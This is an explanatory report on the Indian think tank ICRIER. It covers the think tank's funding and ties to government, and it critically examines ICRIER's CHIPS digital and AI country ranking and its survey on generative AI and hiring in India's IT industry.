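# ICRIER and AI governance in India

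## What is ICRIER, who pays for it and how does it reach Indian policymakers?

The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER) is an economic policy think tank in New Delhi. Economists and senior officials founded it in 1981, and for most of its history it has worked on trade, investment, growth and agriculture. Since 2022 it has also run a research centre on the digital economy with money from Prosus, a Dutch internet investor, and most of its work on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from that centre. ICRIER's researchers treat AI mainly as an economic matter, studying who adopts it, how it affects jobs, which firms gain market power from it, and how a government can measure any of this.

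### From trade to digital policy

K. B. Lall, the founding chairman, believed that India should use analysis to settle its economic relations with other countries, according to *Economic Performance, Power Potential and Global Governance*, a text on ICRIER's website. The more practical aim given on ICRIER's *About Us* page was to advise on dealing with economic shocks from abroad. The founders had close ties to the state. The founder members listed in ICRIER's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) include the economists Montek Singh Ahluwalia and Jagdish Bhagwati, as well as L. K. Jha and I. G. Patel, who both served as governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank.

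ICRIER is legally a not-for-profit society. It says it does research "on cost basis" for Indian ministries, international bodies, domestic organisations and foundations. Indian non-profits must register with the home ministry to accept foreign contributions, and the ministry has renewed ICRIER's registration until June 2029.

Five teams do ICRIER's research, covering growth and employment, trade, agriculture, climate, and the digital economy. The digital team's largest standing commitments are two centres with company names. ICRIER opened the Prosus centre in April 2022 and a telecom centre with the mobile operator Vodafone Idea that May. AI was a minor item at first. In the Prosus centre's first-year plan, ICRIER listed it among emerging technologies, alongside digital currencies and the metaverse. A conference on AI in schools followed in September 2023, and by the winter of 2025–26 most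 of the centre's public events were about AI.

### Who runs it

ICRIER's director and chief executive is Shekhar Aiyar, who was due to take over in November 2025, according to Outlook Business' *IMF Economist Shekhar Aiyar Appointed Director & Chief Executive of ICRIER*. Aiyar came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) after coordinating research on trade and industrial policy there and, earlier, leading its mission to Germany, according to the IMF's *Shekhar Aiyar* page. The chairperson is Pramod Bhasin, founder of the outsourcing company Genpact. Payal Malik, an economist and former adviser to the Competition Commission of India, heads the digital economy team.

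ICRIER's main digital reports carry the name of Deepak Mishra, a former director. He led ICRIER until June 2025 and then left for a senior advisory post at the World Bank, according to INOMICS's *IMF Economist Shekhar Aiyar Appointed New Head of Indian Think Tank ICRIER*. Mishra is the first author of the 2025 report on India's states that the Prosus centre presents in ICRIER's *Newsletter* (2026).

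Business is well represented on ICRIER's board of governors. In 2023–24 its members included Kunal Bahl, founder of the online retailer Snapdeal, and Sanjeev Bikhchandani, founder of the internet company Info Edge. The board also included a former foreign secretary, a former chairman of the national statistical commission and a former under-secretary-general of the United Nations.

### The money

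ICRIER is small relative to the questions it takes on, and it is growing quickly. *Indian Council For Research On International Economic Relations*, a profile on the Indian donation platform Give, lists these totals.

| Year | Income (million rupees) | Spending (million rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 108.3 | 129.1 |
| 2022 | 138.8 | 130.4 |
| 2023 | 164.6 | 143.6 |
| 2024 | 192.7 | 185.2 |
| 2025 | 266.7 | 251.2 |

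ICRIER's income in 2025 was about $3 million, nearly two and a half times the 2021 figure. These are a platform's totals, not audited accounts, and they aren't broken down by source. The project lists in the annual report give a better idea of who funds what.

Part of ICRIER's income comes from an endowment fund, which lets it pursue its own priorities, according to FARM-D's *Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations*, a profile on a website about farm risk. The RBI has also endowed a research chair, and the Infosys Foundation pays for another in agriculture. Most of the rest of the income is for specific projects. In 2023–24 the finance, commerce, telecom, electronics and environment arms of the Indian government paid for work, as did the World Bank, two United Nations agencies and the Gates and Ford foundations. Corporate funders included Walmart, which paid for a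 survey of small firms that do and do not sell online, and Amway, which paid for a study on making India a global hub for turmeric.

The digital team's own list for that year has six entries: the two company centres, two government commissions and two World Bank studies.

In a standard disclaimer printed in its reports, ICRIER promises to refuse corporate money that comes with a prescribed research area outside its own agenda, and to do no research focused on a sponsor's particular product or service. It adds that taking the money implies no endorsement of the sponsor's views. These terms do limit sponsors, but only loosely, because ICRIER's agenda is wide enough to include turmeric, cash machines and 5G, and few sponsors' interests will fall outside it. The disclaimer also allows sponsored research on the rules for a company's industry, where the company has much more at stake than in a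 study of one product.

For example, in September 2023 ICRIER began two projects on taxing sweetened beverages, both led by Arpita Mukherjee. The World Health Organization's India office paid for one, on how taxes and subsidies could limit sugar intake. The Indian Beverage Association paid for the other, on fiscal policy that would limit sugar and also support investment and competitiveness in the industry. The projects' questions differ in line with their funders' interests, but this does not prove that either funder distorted a finding.

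In 2023–24 ICRIER introduced variable pay for its staff, tied to "project generation, execution quality and timeliness". Mishra, then director, reported higher productivity and fewer departures. A researcher whose pay depends partly on bringing in projects also has a financial reason to keep funders content, despite the disclaimer.

### The Prosus Centre

The ICRIER Prosus Centre for Internet and Digital Economy (IPCIDE, here the Prosus Centre) has been the main home of this digital work since 2022. At the launch, Prosus (2022) put India's digital economy at $250 billion and expected it to reach $800 billion by 2030. Bhasin spoke of a platform "to inform and shape public discourse". The first grant ran from April 2022 to March 2025. ICRIER has since announced a three-year renewal, with the stated aim of keeping the centre among "the most influential thought leaders" on India's digital transformation.

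The centre now works on four themes:

- the State of India's Digital Economy (SIDE) report, its annual flagship, which compares India with other countries and Indian states with each other;
- digital public infrastructure and platforms, including data governance and digital labour platforms;
- startups and competition, including how startups deal with the largest technology companies;
- emerging technology, which covers AI in the labour market and in particular sectors, and the ethics and governance of AI.

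Prosus has a commercial interest in nearly all of this. It owns PayU, a payments and credit business in India. It was the largest shareholder in the food-delivery company Swiggy when Swiggy went public in 2024, and it has been a major investor in the online marketplace Meesho. Rules on delivery workers, payment systems, data and the conduct of large platforms all affect the value of such holdings. An owner of platforms may want light regulation, while an investor in young companies may want the state to restrain Google or Amazon. The centre's recommendations are therefore best judged one at a time, since they may not all favour the same approach.

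The centre's advisory board includes Prosus's India head and several former senior officials. The newsletter lists three new members: R. S. Sharma, who ran the authority that issues India's digital identity numbers and later chaired the telecom regulator; Arvind Gupta, a former head of the government's citizen-engagement platform; and the computer scientist Pankaj Jalote. Prosus therefore helps guide the centre as well as fund it, and the former officials know how ministries make decisions and whom to contact.

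Prosus helps fund the flagship SIDE report, but the RBI endowment also helped ICRIER contribute to the 2024 report and hold its launch conference.

### Digital public infrastructure and the G20

ICRIER gained much of its access to government on digital questions through the idea of digital public infrastructure (DPI), which means shared digital systems on which public agencies and private firms build their own services.

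Aadhaar, India's identity system, is the first standard example. Each enrolled resident has a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. A bank opening an account can send the number and a fingerprint to the central database and learn whether they match, so it doesn't need to build its own identity check. The other example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts instantly. A customer can scan a shopkeeper's code with any approved app, and UPI carries the instruction to both banks even if the shopkeeper uses a different bank and app. ICRIER counts 300 million UPI users in India. The model is limited, however, because by ICRIER's count 45% of Indians have no internet access.

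India held the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, from December 2022 to November 2023, and the government used it to promote this model abroad. ICRIER already had experience with the forum. The Ford Foundation's *Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER)* grant record shows $15,000 in 2018 for ICRIER's tenth annual G20 conference. During India's presidency, several ministries hired ICRIER at the same time.

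ICRIER's most prominent job, which was unrelated to technology, was to serve with the Center for Global Development in Washington as secretariat to an expert group on reforming the World Bank and similar lenders. The finance ministry paid ICRIER for this work. N. K. Singh, a life member of ICRIER, and the American economist Lawrence Summers convened the group. ICRIER says the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed the group's two-volume report in Marrakech in October 2023. ICRIER also worked for the commerce ministry, with the International Trade Centre in Geneva, on helping small firms to trade. That work contributed to a "Jaipur Call for Action", which the G20 leaders' declaration mentions.

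Two of ICRIER's G20 assignments were on digital policy. From January to September 2023 it was knowledge partner to the finance ministry and the state farm-lending bank NABARD in the working group on financial inclusion. A knowledge partner drafts background papers and presentations for the officials who negotiate. ICRIER helped prepare policy recommendations on using digital public infrastructure (DPI) to widen access to finance. The other assignment was for the telecom department, in the working group on the digital economy. ICRIER wrote a report called "Connecting the Unconnected", on last-mile connections and affordable internet, and helped run a side event in Hyderabad with panels on universal connectivity, high-speed broadband and green telecom. DPI was not the main subject of this assignment.

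ICRIER's researchers also wrote about DPI under their own names. In June 2023 Mansi Kedia, then head of the digital team, published a brief with David Eaves on financing DPI for the T20, the G20's forum of think tanks. The Gates Foundation gave ICRIER a three-year grant, from October 2023 to September 2026, to help spread three ideas that India had championed, including DPI. Part of the money went towards a worldwide community of practitioners. A field study on extending the use of UPI took place at the same time.

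ICRIER acted as a useful assistant in this work. It had a leading part in the shared bank-reform secretariat. On DPI, it supplied drafts, briefs and meetings for a policy the government had already chosen, and later took foundation money to help spread that policy. Mishra wrote that ICRIER had historically been a trusted adviser to the government and that the presidency was a chance to "relive that experience", which suggests that some of the old closeness had faded.

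### Commissions, briefings and the AI summit

ICRIER's most direct route to government on digital matters has been a commission. In September 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which also leads on AI policy, engaged ICRIER to estimate how much value and employment India's digital economy creates, using national accounts and a survey of companies, and to project both to 2029–30. ICRIER describes the result as the first official estimate of the digital economy's share of national output. Five of the eight people on the ministry's project also worked in the Prosus Centre, and the annual report presents the centre's SIDE research as a complement to the ministry's study. A company's grant therefore helped to build expertise that the government then hired. This is a common way for think tanks to grow, and it gives the funder a kind of influence that disclaimers don't cover.

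ICRIER also contributes to government consultations. Its researchers took part in those held by the committee drafting a digital competition law, and the Vodafone Idea centre's study of 5G rules was an input to the telecom regulator's consultations. The annual report says the trade team's study of women at land border posts "informed" two circulars from the customs board, but its digital chapter reports no similarly specific effect on a government document.

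ICRIER reaches officials through conferences and briefings. According to Prosus (2025), participants at the centre's launch of its 2025 SIDE report in Delhi that March included Amitabh Kant, then the prime minister's G20 representative, Debjani Ghosh of the government's policy body NITI Aayog, and Neeraj Mittal, the top civil servant in the telecom department. ICRIER staff also presented the report at NITI Aayog, the finance ministry, the RBI and the telecom regulator. ICRIER now says that government bodies increasingly use the SIDE report "as an evidence base for policy decisions", but it names no body or decision, and the briefings alone don't show that the report influenced policy.

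The centre also invites people other than officials and sponsors to its events. In 2023 it held a roundtable on a proposed Digital India Act with the technology industry association NASSCOM and IT for Change, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. IT for Change's director, Anita Gurumurthy, later spoke on an AI panel at a SIDE launch. According to the group's *AI, Economy, State and Society*, the panel's premise was that many Indians use AI while advanced economies capture most of the value.

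In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the latest in a series of international meetings that Britain began in 2023. In the months before the summit, the Prosus Centre held online events, including a webinar series on the ethics and governance of AI. On 4 November 2025 the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, discussed whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive. In late January 2026 Shankar Maruwada spoke on whether digital public infrastructure could open up access to computing power and data, which a few companies control.

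ICRIER played a modest part in the summit week. Its newsletter lists three engagements, of which ICRIER co-organised only one, a working breakfast for European and Indian think tanks on the sidelines of the summit on 18 February. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised another, on competition and innovation in AI. The MacArthur Foundation and IT for Change organised the third, on India's governance choices and geopolitical ambitions.

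## How does ICRIER rank countries on digitalisation and AI, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

The Prosus Centre's SIDE report ranks countries by how far their economies have gone digital. Its authors started it because they thought established rankings put India too low. In the 2026 edition, India ranks fifth of 71 countries overall and fourth on AI. The overall result depends heavily on ICRIER's decision to count a country's total digital activity as well as the activity of its average person. The AI result is based mostly on scores and data from other organisations' AI indices.

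### Why rankings of India disagree

The IMF and Stanford University rank India very differently on AI. NDTV reported in 2024 that the IMF's AI Preparedness Index put India 72nd of 174 countries, with a score of 0.49 compared with Singapore's 0.80. ICRIER now gives India's position as 71st. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy index ranks India in the top five of 36 countries. According to *State of India’s Digital Economy, 2026* (Mishra, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), India is also about 130th on the International Telecommunication Union's index of digital access and skills, about 46th on the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of government readiness for AI, and in the top ten on the Global AI Index from the news company Tortoise Media.

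The disagreement became public at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026), the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, named the United States, Denmark and Singapore as the three best-prepared countries and put India among the emerging economies "in the higher spectrum". India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, objected to India being described as second-tier. He said Stanford ranked it third and that it was "clearly in the first" group, according to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026). NDTV's *'It Was The Moderator'* (2026) reports that Georgieva later blamed the panel's moderator, who she said "was speculating". Mishra and colleagues open their report with this exchange, though they date it to February and attribute the second-tier label to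 the IMF's index.

They object mainly that most of that index's indicators are amounts per person or shares of GDP. A country can have hundreds of millions of internet users and still score poorly because a large part of its population is offline. Yet size is an advantage in AI, since a large population supplies more users, data and specialists. The authors also object that the index contains little about AI itself and doesn't count AI users or measure computing capacity or model development. They find its results implausible too, because seven of the top ten countries are European and China ranks 30th.

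The IMF designed its index for a different purpose, to measure how ready an economy is to adopt AI, not whether it leads in inventing it. Its method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, says this focus allows comparison across all economies. The index is the simple average of four parts: digital infrastructure, skills and labour markets, innovation and trade, and regulation. Per-person measures suit that purpose because if most workers have no internet connection and little schooling, AI will be slow to reach them, however many engineers the country has. Georgieva acknowledged the side effect at Davos, where she said China was too big to rank high.

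ICRIER is right that the IMF's index is a poor guide to which countries will shape AI. It is less persuasive when it praises Stanford's index for rewarding scale, because the dispute is about whether an index should reward scale. The IMF also weakened its own case when Georgieva told the Davos audience "And then we rank countries," because its note advises against using the index for ranking and warns that many of the inputs are opinion surveys.

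### From CHIP to CHIPS

ICRIER had already made similar arguments before the Davos exchange. Its *State of India’s Digital Economy (SIDE) Report, 2025* accused the IMF, two United Nations bodies and the Portulans Institute, a Washington research group, of underestimating large emerging markets.

ICRIER's alternative index began in 2023 as CHIP, which had four pillars. Connect covers the price, speed and reach of phone and internet services. Harness covers what people and firms do with those services, such as shopping, making payments and exporting services. Innovate covers startups and newer technologies, and Protect covers cybersecurity. The 2024 edition was renamed CHIPS after adding a fifth pillar, Sustain, which covers areas such as electronic waste and renewable energy.

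The 2025 edition compared 32 countries on 47 indicators and ranked India eighth. This national rank does not show the gaps between India's states. A companion report that year found digital access concentrated in the more advanced states, such as Delhi, Kerala, Maharashtra and Haryana.

For 2026, ICRIER more than doubled the number of countries in the ranking, to 71, which together produce 96% of world GDP. A country qualified if it had data for at least 80% of the indicators and either more than 20 million people or a GDP above $100 billion. ICRIER made an exception for Rwanda, which it regards as a regional digital leader. It also added AI indicators to every pillar except Sustain.

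### How the index works

The 2026 index groups 58 indicators into 16 sub-pillars, and groups those into the five pillars. ICRIER calculates the whole index twice, once for scale, which is a country's total digital activity, and once for intensity, which is that activity per person, user, firm or unit of GDP. For internet users, scale is the number of users and intensity is their share of the population.

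Indicators come in different units, so the authors convert each to a score from 0 to 100:

score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

On each indicator, ICRIER gives the lowest country in the sample 0 and the highest 100. It reverses the formula where a high value is bad, as with ransomware attacks. It then averages the indicators within each sub-pillar and the sub-pillars within each pillar. Connect, Harness and Innovate each count for one quarter of the total. Protect and Sustain count for one eighth each, because ICRIER has less confidence in their data. The final score is the average of the scale and intensity results.

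The indicator for AI users shows the effect of this last step. China has 20.5% of the users in ICRIER's count and India has 19.9%, so China scores 100 on scale and India about 97. India's combined score is 57.5, which implies an intensity score of only about 18. That score is low because most Indians don't use AI. Singapore has few users, but they make up a very high share of its population, and its combined score is 47.9. India therefore ranks above Singapore on this indicator even though a Singaporean is much more likely to use AI.

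The overall scores follow from the pillar scores, which Mishra and colleagues publish with scale and intensity already combined.

| Pillar | Weight | India | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 1/4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| Harness | 1/4 | 36.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 |
| Innovate | 1/4 | 21.3 | 40.5 | 82.2 |
| Protect and Sustain (average) | 1/8 each | 42.1 | 45.8 | 57.3 |
| Overall | | 36.9 | 51.6 | 64.4 |

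India's score is (47.6 + 36.8 + 21.3 + 42.1) / 4 ≈ 36.9. That puts it fifth, just behind Singapore and the United Kingdom, which both score 38.2, and ahead of the United Arab Emirates on 34.6. The United States and China score much higher.

India's best pillar is Harness, where it ranks third in the world, in large part because it has so many users. But Indians are less likely to use digital services than people elsewhere in the G20. India has 31% of the group's population but only 15% of its online shoppers and 14% of its digital payment users. On intensity of use alone, India trails the United Arab Emirates, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil within the BRICS group of emerging economies.

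### The separate AI index

Fifteen of the 58 indicators concern AI, and ICRIER also combines these into a separate AI index covering 64 of the 71 countries. The United States leads with 89.5, followed by China with 48.6, Singapore with 38.6 and India with 37.1.

| AI indicator | United States | China | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skills of the workforce | 94.9 | no data | 21.8 | 100 |
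| AI users | 40.1 | 58.7 | 47.9 | 57.5 |
| AI talent | 100 | 25.3 | 29.3 | 41.4 |
| Compute capacity | 100 | 88.5 | 44.9 | 52.3 |
| AI infrastructure | 100 | 65.8 | 49.5 | 14.1 |
| Private investment | 75.7 | 7.7 | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| Open-source models | 100 | 26.2 | 18.7 | 0.7 |

India's strengths are its people and its many users, while its main weakness is a lack of funding. In the 2024 data that ICRIER uses, AI startups in India raised about $1.2 billion of private investment, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $109 billion in the United States. Computing is harder to judge because India scores higher than Singapore on Oxford Insights' measure of compute capacity but far lower on Tortoise's measure of AI infrastructure. ICRIER concludes that India lacks computing capacity comparable to that of the United States or China.

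The skills score should be read with care because it comes from LinkedIn. It compares how often AI skills appear among members' main skills with the average for similar occupations worldwide. India's score of 100 therefore covers only people with LinkedIn profiles, a small and relatively educated part of its workforce. China has no skills score. When a figure is missing, the authors drop that indicator for the country and spread its weight over the other indicators.

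India's lead over the countries ranked below it depends heavily on the skills indicator, which uses LinkedIn data. ICRIER doesn't state the weights in the AI index, but a simple average of the available scores comes within a point of the published total for each of the top four countries. Without the skills indicator, India's average would fall from about 37 to about 33, level with the published score of the fifth-placed country. Other countries' scores would also change, so India might still keep fourth place.

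### Testing the result

India's overall fifth place changes little when the pillars are weighted differently. If all five pillars counted equally, India would score about 38.0 and still be fifth. If Protect and Sustain were left out, it would move up to fourth. The balance between scale and intensity matters much more. Giving scale half the weight is reasonable for measuring how much a country counts in the world's digital economy, but it is a bad choice for measuring how well the economy serves a typical citizen, for which the intensity scores are the better guide.

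Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that India's rise from eighth to fifth is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Some of the gain is real, since the number of internet users in India grew by 8.8% in a year, compared with an average of 2.1% in the other nine countries in the top ten. But the researchers also dropped several indicators for lack of data, including the gender gap in internet use, and India had done relatively badly on some of these. They added AI indicators, on which India does well, and AI now makes up nearly a quarter of the overall score under the stated weights.

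The larger sample helped India too, because each score depends on the best and worst countries in the group. If India's download speed is 100 megabits per second, the fastest country's is 400 and the slowest country's is 50, India scores 14. If a new country joins with a speed of 10, India's score rises to 23, even though its speed hasn't changed. Countries near the top gain less from this than those further down. The authors advise "some caution" in comparing ranks across years, but they don't say how many of the three places come from the changes in method.

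The Protect and Sustain pillars produce some odd results. Kenya ranks second in the world on the two combined and Ethiopia fourth, while Switzerland comes last. This is partly because the reversed formula rewards countries for having few ransomware victims, email leaks and discarded devices, and countries with less digital activity tend to have fewer of all three. India ranks only 32nd on the two pillars, but they add more points to its total than Harness does.

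The AI index is the less reliable of the two rankings. Mishra and colleagues describe it as a "structured recombination" of existing indices. Six of its 15 indicators come from Tortoise, five from Stanford and two from Oxford Insights. The authors prefer these three organisations' methods to the IMF's, so India's high place on ICRIER's AI index can't independently confirm that Stanford was right. They admit that many of the indicators measure inputs, such as patents, skills and startup funding, rather than results such as productivity or exports. They earlier criticised other indices for penalising poorer countries twice by mixing inputs with outcomes, and they acknowledge relaxing their own rule for AI. For the same reason, they call their finding that developing countries do better on AI than on older digital technology "suggestive rather than conclusive".

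Another problem is that ICRIER's main methodological idea, balancing scale and intensity, barely applies to its AI ranking. According to the report's annex, only three of the 15 AI indicators use different units for scale and intensity: AI users, private investment and newly funded companies. The other 12 use the same unit in both versions, so averaging the two changes nothing. Skills, for example, are measured as a rate in both. Conference papers on responsible AI are counted as a raw total in both, which favours large countries even in the version meant to correct for size.

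The figures for AI users are also hard to check. The annex lists OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, as the sources. Neither offers its chatbot in mainland China, yet ICRIER credits China with 20.5% of the world's AI users, more than any other country, without explaining how it reached that figure. The claim that developing countries have 72% of users depends partly on it. Leaving China out of the count entirely would reduce their share to about 65%, so they would still have most of the users, but China's own ranking on this indicator is much less certain.

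The annex also contains smaller errors. The final weights printed for the Connect indicators add up to about a third of the total instead of the stated quarter. The mistake seems to be in the table, not the calculation, because the published country scores match the stated weights. In the Innovate pillar, two AI research indicators have weights of 0.25 and the other three AI indicators have weights of 0.17, although the text says indicators within a sub-pillar count equally.

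Detailed outside criticism of CHIPS is hard to find. The nearest thing to a case for the opposite approach is the IMF's note, which predates the 2026 report. Helani Galpaya, who heads LIRNEasia, a digital policy think tank in Sri Lanka, took part in the discussion at the report's launch conference on 1 June 2026. According to Sudusinghe (2026), in *LIRNEasia CEO Helani Galpaya at the Launch of State of India’s Digital*, she spoke about what the findings mean beyond India. Galpaya also sits on the Prosus Centre's advisory board, so her comments are not the independent review that an index cited by politicians should have.

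### How the press and the government used the ranking

Indian news outlets reported the ranking as soon as ICRIER released the study on 29 May 2026. Rediff's *India Emerges As A Leader In Digital Economy And AI* (2026) credited the result to rising AI adoption and strong digital infrastructure. The Pioneer's *India ranks 4th globally on AI performance; 5th in digital economy rankings* (2026) led with India's position ahead of Germany, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada in the "AI race". A news agency story in The Tribune's *Digital colossus* (2026) called India "a premier digital superpower".

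Some coverage did include the bad news. NewKerala's *India Ranks 5th in Global Digital Economy, 4th in AI Performance* (2026) noted that India attracts only 1% of private AI investment. In the television trade press, *India climbs to 5th in global digital economy rankings, 4th in AI* (2026) put the investment gap under its headline. Its opening reported the climb of three places without mentioning that changes in method had contributed to it.

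The government had wanted a better ranking than the IMF's for some time. After Davos, its Digital India website published Vaishnaw's argument under the title *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). On 12 August 2026, shortly before Independence Day, the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) used ICRIER's overall ranking in a factsheet, *Empowering Governance through Digital Infrastructure* (2026). The factsheet called India "the world's fifth-largest digitalised economy" and said it ranked fourth in the G20, where India is one place higher because Singapore isn't a member.

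"Fifth-largest" is a misreading, since half of the CHIPS score measures intensity, not size. The bureau also left out the AI ranking, India's 32nd place on Protect and Sustain, the authors' warning about comparisons with earlier years, and their explanation of how the new method helped India. The factsheet presents the overall rank as an achievement of India's digital programme and doesn't connect it to any particular policy decision.

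## What has ICRIER found about AI and jobs in India?

ICRIER's main finding on AI and jobs is that generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, has slowed hiring in India's IT industry without causing mass job losses. The finding comes from *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), which used a survey supported by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The survey is good evidence that many firms have cut back on junior staff, but much weaker evidence about the total number of jobs, because it had no question about how a firm's whole workforce had changed.

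### Who answered the survey

Mishra and colleagues chose to study the IT industry because they expected AI to threaten jobs there first. By their count, India has nearly five million software developers, and many of them do the standardised work that AI handles well. The investor Vinod Khosla has predicted that AI will replace all IT services within five years.

A survey company interviewed 651 people in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, 72% of them in person and the rest online. They worked for IT service companies, software makers, back-office outsourcing firms, engineering centres (many owned by foreign companies) and startups. An appendix counts 620 separate firms, because some large companies supplied more than one respondent, although the executive summary refers to "651 IT firms".

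The interviewers approached about 6,500 people, and one in ten took part. Half of the respondents worked at firms with 500 or fewer employees. The authors call the sample "broadly representative" of the industry but also, on the same page, "not fully representative".

The survey had 21 questions, and most of those about change covered only its direction, not its size. This made them easy to answer, and every respondent completed the survey. But a firm that shed 2% of its junior staff and one that shed 40% would both have answered "decrease".

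### Hiring, output and training

Among respondents, 65% said AI had reduced the number of workers their firm was hiring and 24% said it had increased it. In response to a separate question about workforce changes over the previous 24 months, 55% reported a decline at entry level and 35% an increase. At mid level, 42% reported an increase and 25% a decline, while 82% reported no change among senior staff.

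The question about levels didn't mention AI, so the answers also reflect weak demand and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. It asked about the number of staff, not the pace of hiring, and most respondents reported having fewer junior staff than two years earlier. Mishra and colleagues summarise this more mildly as "slower hiring at the entry level".

An appendix breaks down the answers by the firm's annual revenue.

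| Annual revenue (rupees) | AI reduced hiring | AI increased hiring | Fewer entry-level staff | More entry-level staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 million | 65% | 28% | 50% | 37% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 62% | 26% | 57% | 35% |
| 1 billion to 5 billion | 67% | 22% | 54% | 41% |
| 5 billion or more | 67% | 18% | 60% | 20% |

The largest firms had the worst balance at entry level. The authors describe no weighting by size, so a firm with 50 employees seems to count as much as one with 50,000. The share of junior jobs at firms cutting junior staff is therefore probably higher than 55%.

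Respondents also named the divisions of their firm that AI had affected most, and 72% put software development among the top three. They reported how each of these divisions had changed. In 731 of the 1,928 answers, the team had shrunk while its output had grown, and in 208 the opposite was true. Mishra and colleagues treat this ratio of 3.5 to 1 as a sign of higher productivity. Divisions with higher output and lower costs outnumbered those with lower output and higher costs by about two to one.

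Firms had done little to retrain their staff. Only 4% had given AI training to more than half of their workforce in the past year, and 89% had trained a quarter or less. The authors attribute this partly to a shortage of trainers. However, the answer 70% of respondents chose, "Not finding enough people with necessary talent and skills", could just as well refer to recruits.

Among respondents, 44% expected AI to cause no major change in the size of their workforce over the next two years, 28% expected growth and 27% expected a decline.

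### Do the most exposed occupations gain?

The report's central argument is about AI exposure, which is how far AI can affect an occupation's tasks, whether by replacing the worker or helping. If AI mainly replaced people, demand should fall most in the most exposed occupations. Mishra and colleagues found the opposite, which they write "took us by surprise".

Respondents rated 14 occupations for exposure on a scale from 1 to 5. Statisticians and mathematicians came top with an average of 3.86, followed by application developers with 3.39. Human resources and legal staff came last, at about 2.3. Respondents also said how AI had changed demand for each occupation, and the authors turned the answers into numbers:

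- increased a lot: +1.5
- increased a little: +0.5
- remained the same: 0
- decreased: −1

They averaged these numbers for each occupation and fitted a straight line through the 14 points:

demand = 0.318 × exposure − 0.718

Each extra point of exposure is associated with a demand score about 0.32 higher. The R² is 0.51, so differences in exposure account for about half of the variation in demand between occupations.

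The scoring makes it hard to say whether demand for a given occupation rose or fell overall. Suppose 45% of firms say demand for an occupation increased a lot and 55% say it decreased. Its score is 0.45 × 1.5 − 0.55 = +0.125, so the occupation appears to be growing even though most firms reported lower demand. The uneven scale doesn't by itself explain why the line slopes upwards, but it weakens the claim that a score above zero means more firms reported increases than decreases.

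A bigger problem is that the same people judged both exposure and demand, in adjacent columns of one table. The questionnaire didn't define exposure. A manager who had just bought AI tools for a growing team of developers could easily rate the developers high on both, even if the tools had nothing to do with the growth. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that firms may be applying AI to the tasks for which demand is rising fastest. In that case demand would be driving the use of AI, and the chart would look the same.

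Independent measures of jobs' exposure to AI would help, but India has few. *India's Jobs in Transition*, from ICPP, a policy centre at Ashoka University, calls for an Indian counterpart to O*NET, the American database of the tasks and skills in each occupation.

Other survey answers also complicate the result. In an open question about which roles AI was phasing out across the industry, respondents most often named data entry and clerical work, with 227 mentions. Manual software testing had 105 and entry-level programming 95. Yet clerks and secretaries have a positive demand score on the chart. That score comes from a question about the respondent's own firm, not the industry, but the authors don't try to reconcile the answers. The mentions of entry-level programming suggest that "software developers" is too broad a category, because demand for experienced developers can rise while firms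 stop hiring beginners.

The pattern is also weaker in firms with revenue of 5 billion rupees or more, which have most of the jobs. In these firms, the R² falls to 0.30. For an occupation with an exposure of 3, the fitted line gives a demand score of about 0.05, compared with 0.26 to 0.31 in smaller firms.

### From slower hiring to "no evidence" of large job losses

Mishra and colleagues found "no evidence to support apocalyptic predictions of large-scale job losses", but their survey had little chance of finding any. It had no comparison group of similar firms that didn't use AI, and no interviews from before firms adopted it. It also covered only firms that still existed. The authors argue that this makes them underestimate job creation, because startups that don't exist yet will provide many future jobs, but the survey also missed any firms that had closed.

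The survey answers about individual divisions suggest fewer jobs. Respondents rated the change in team size from −2 (a significant decrease) to +2 (a significant increase), and the average was below zero in every division, ranging from −0.15 to −0.70. A score of −1 meant a modest decrease, so the typical respondent wasn't describing drastic cuts. Software teams, which respondents most often named as affected by AI, had one of the smallest declines, although the appendices show this pattern mainly in medium-sized and large firms.

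The survey found 731 divisions that produced more with fewer people, which the paper describes as consistent with AI augmenting workers instead of displacing them. This reading is odd because at least 38% of the most affected divisions lost staff. Some of those staff may have moved to other teams in the same firm, but the survey didn't cover this.

Mishra and colleagues use official data to show that total employment grew. In the Periodic Labour Force Survey, the government's survey of households, employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. In information services it rose from 731,000 to about 810,000. These figures carry weight because they come from households rather than managers' impressions, and a rise of about a third in two years is evidence against a collapse. The number of IT managers and technicians fell while the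 number of software developers and analysts grew, which fits ICRIER's own survey. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the period begins before most firms could have used generative AI, and it ends more than a year before ICRIER's interviews began.

The company data are harder to interpret. Among about 750 IT firms, spending on wages rose from 37% of revenue in 2020–21 to 49% in 2024–25. The authors suggest that firms were paying for more skilled staff. That is possible, but a rising wage share doesn't show that firms employed more people. It would also be surprising if AI were saving a lot of labour.

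The prediction of more jobs in the long run comes from economic theory and conversations with industry experts. Mishra and colleagues distinguish "profit centres", such as software teams, from "cost centres", such as human resources and finance. They expect firms to use AI at first to cut staff in cost centres. Later, lower costs lead to lower prices, customers buy more, and firms hire again in both kinds of centre. They note that this requires competition, because a monopolist could keep the savings as profit.

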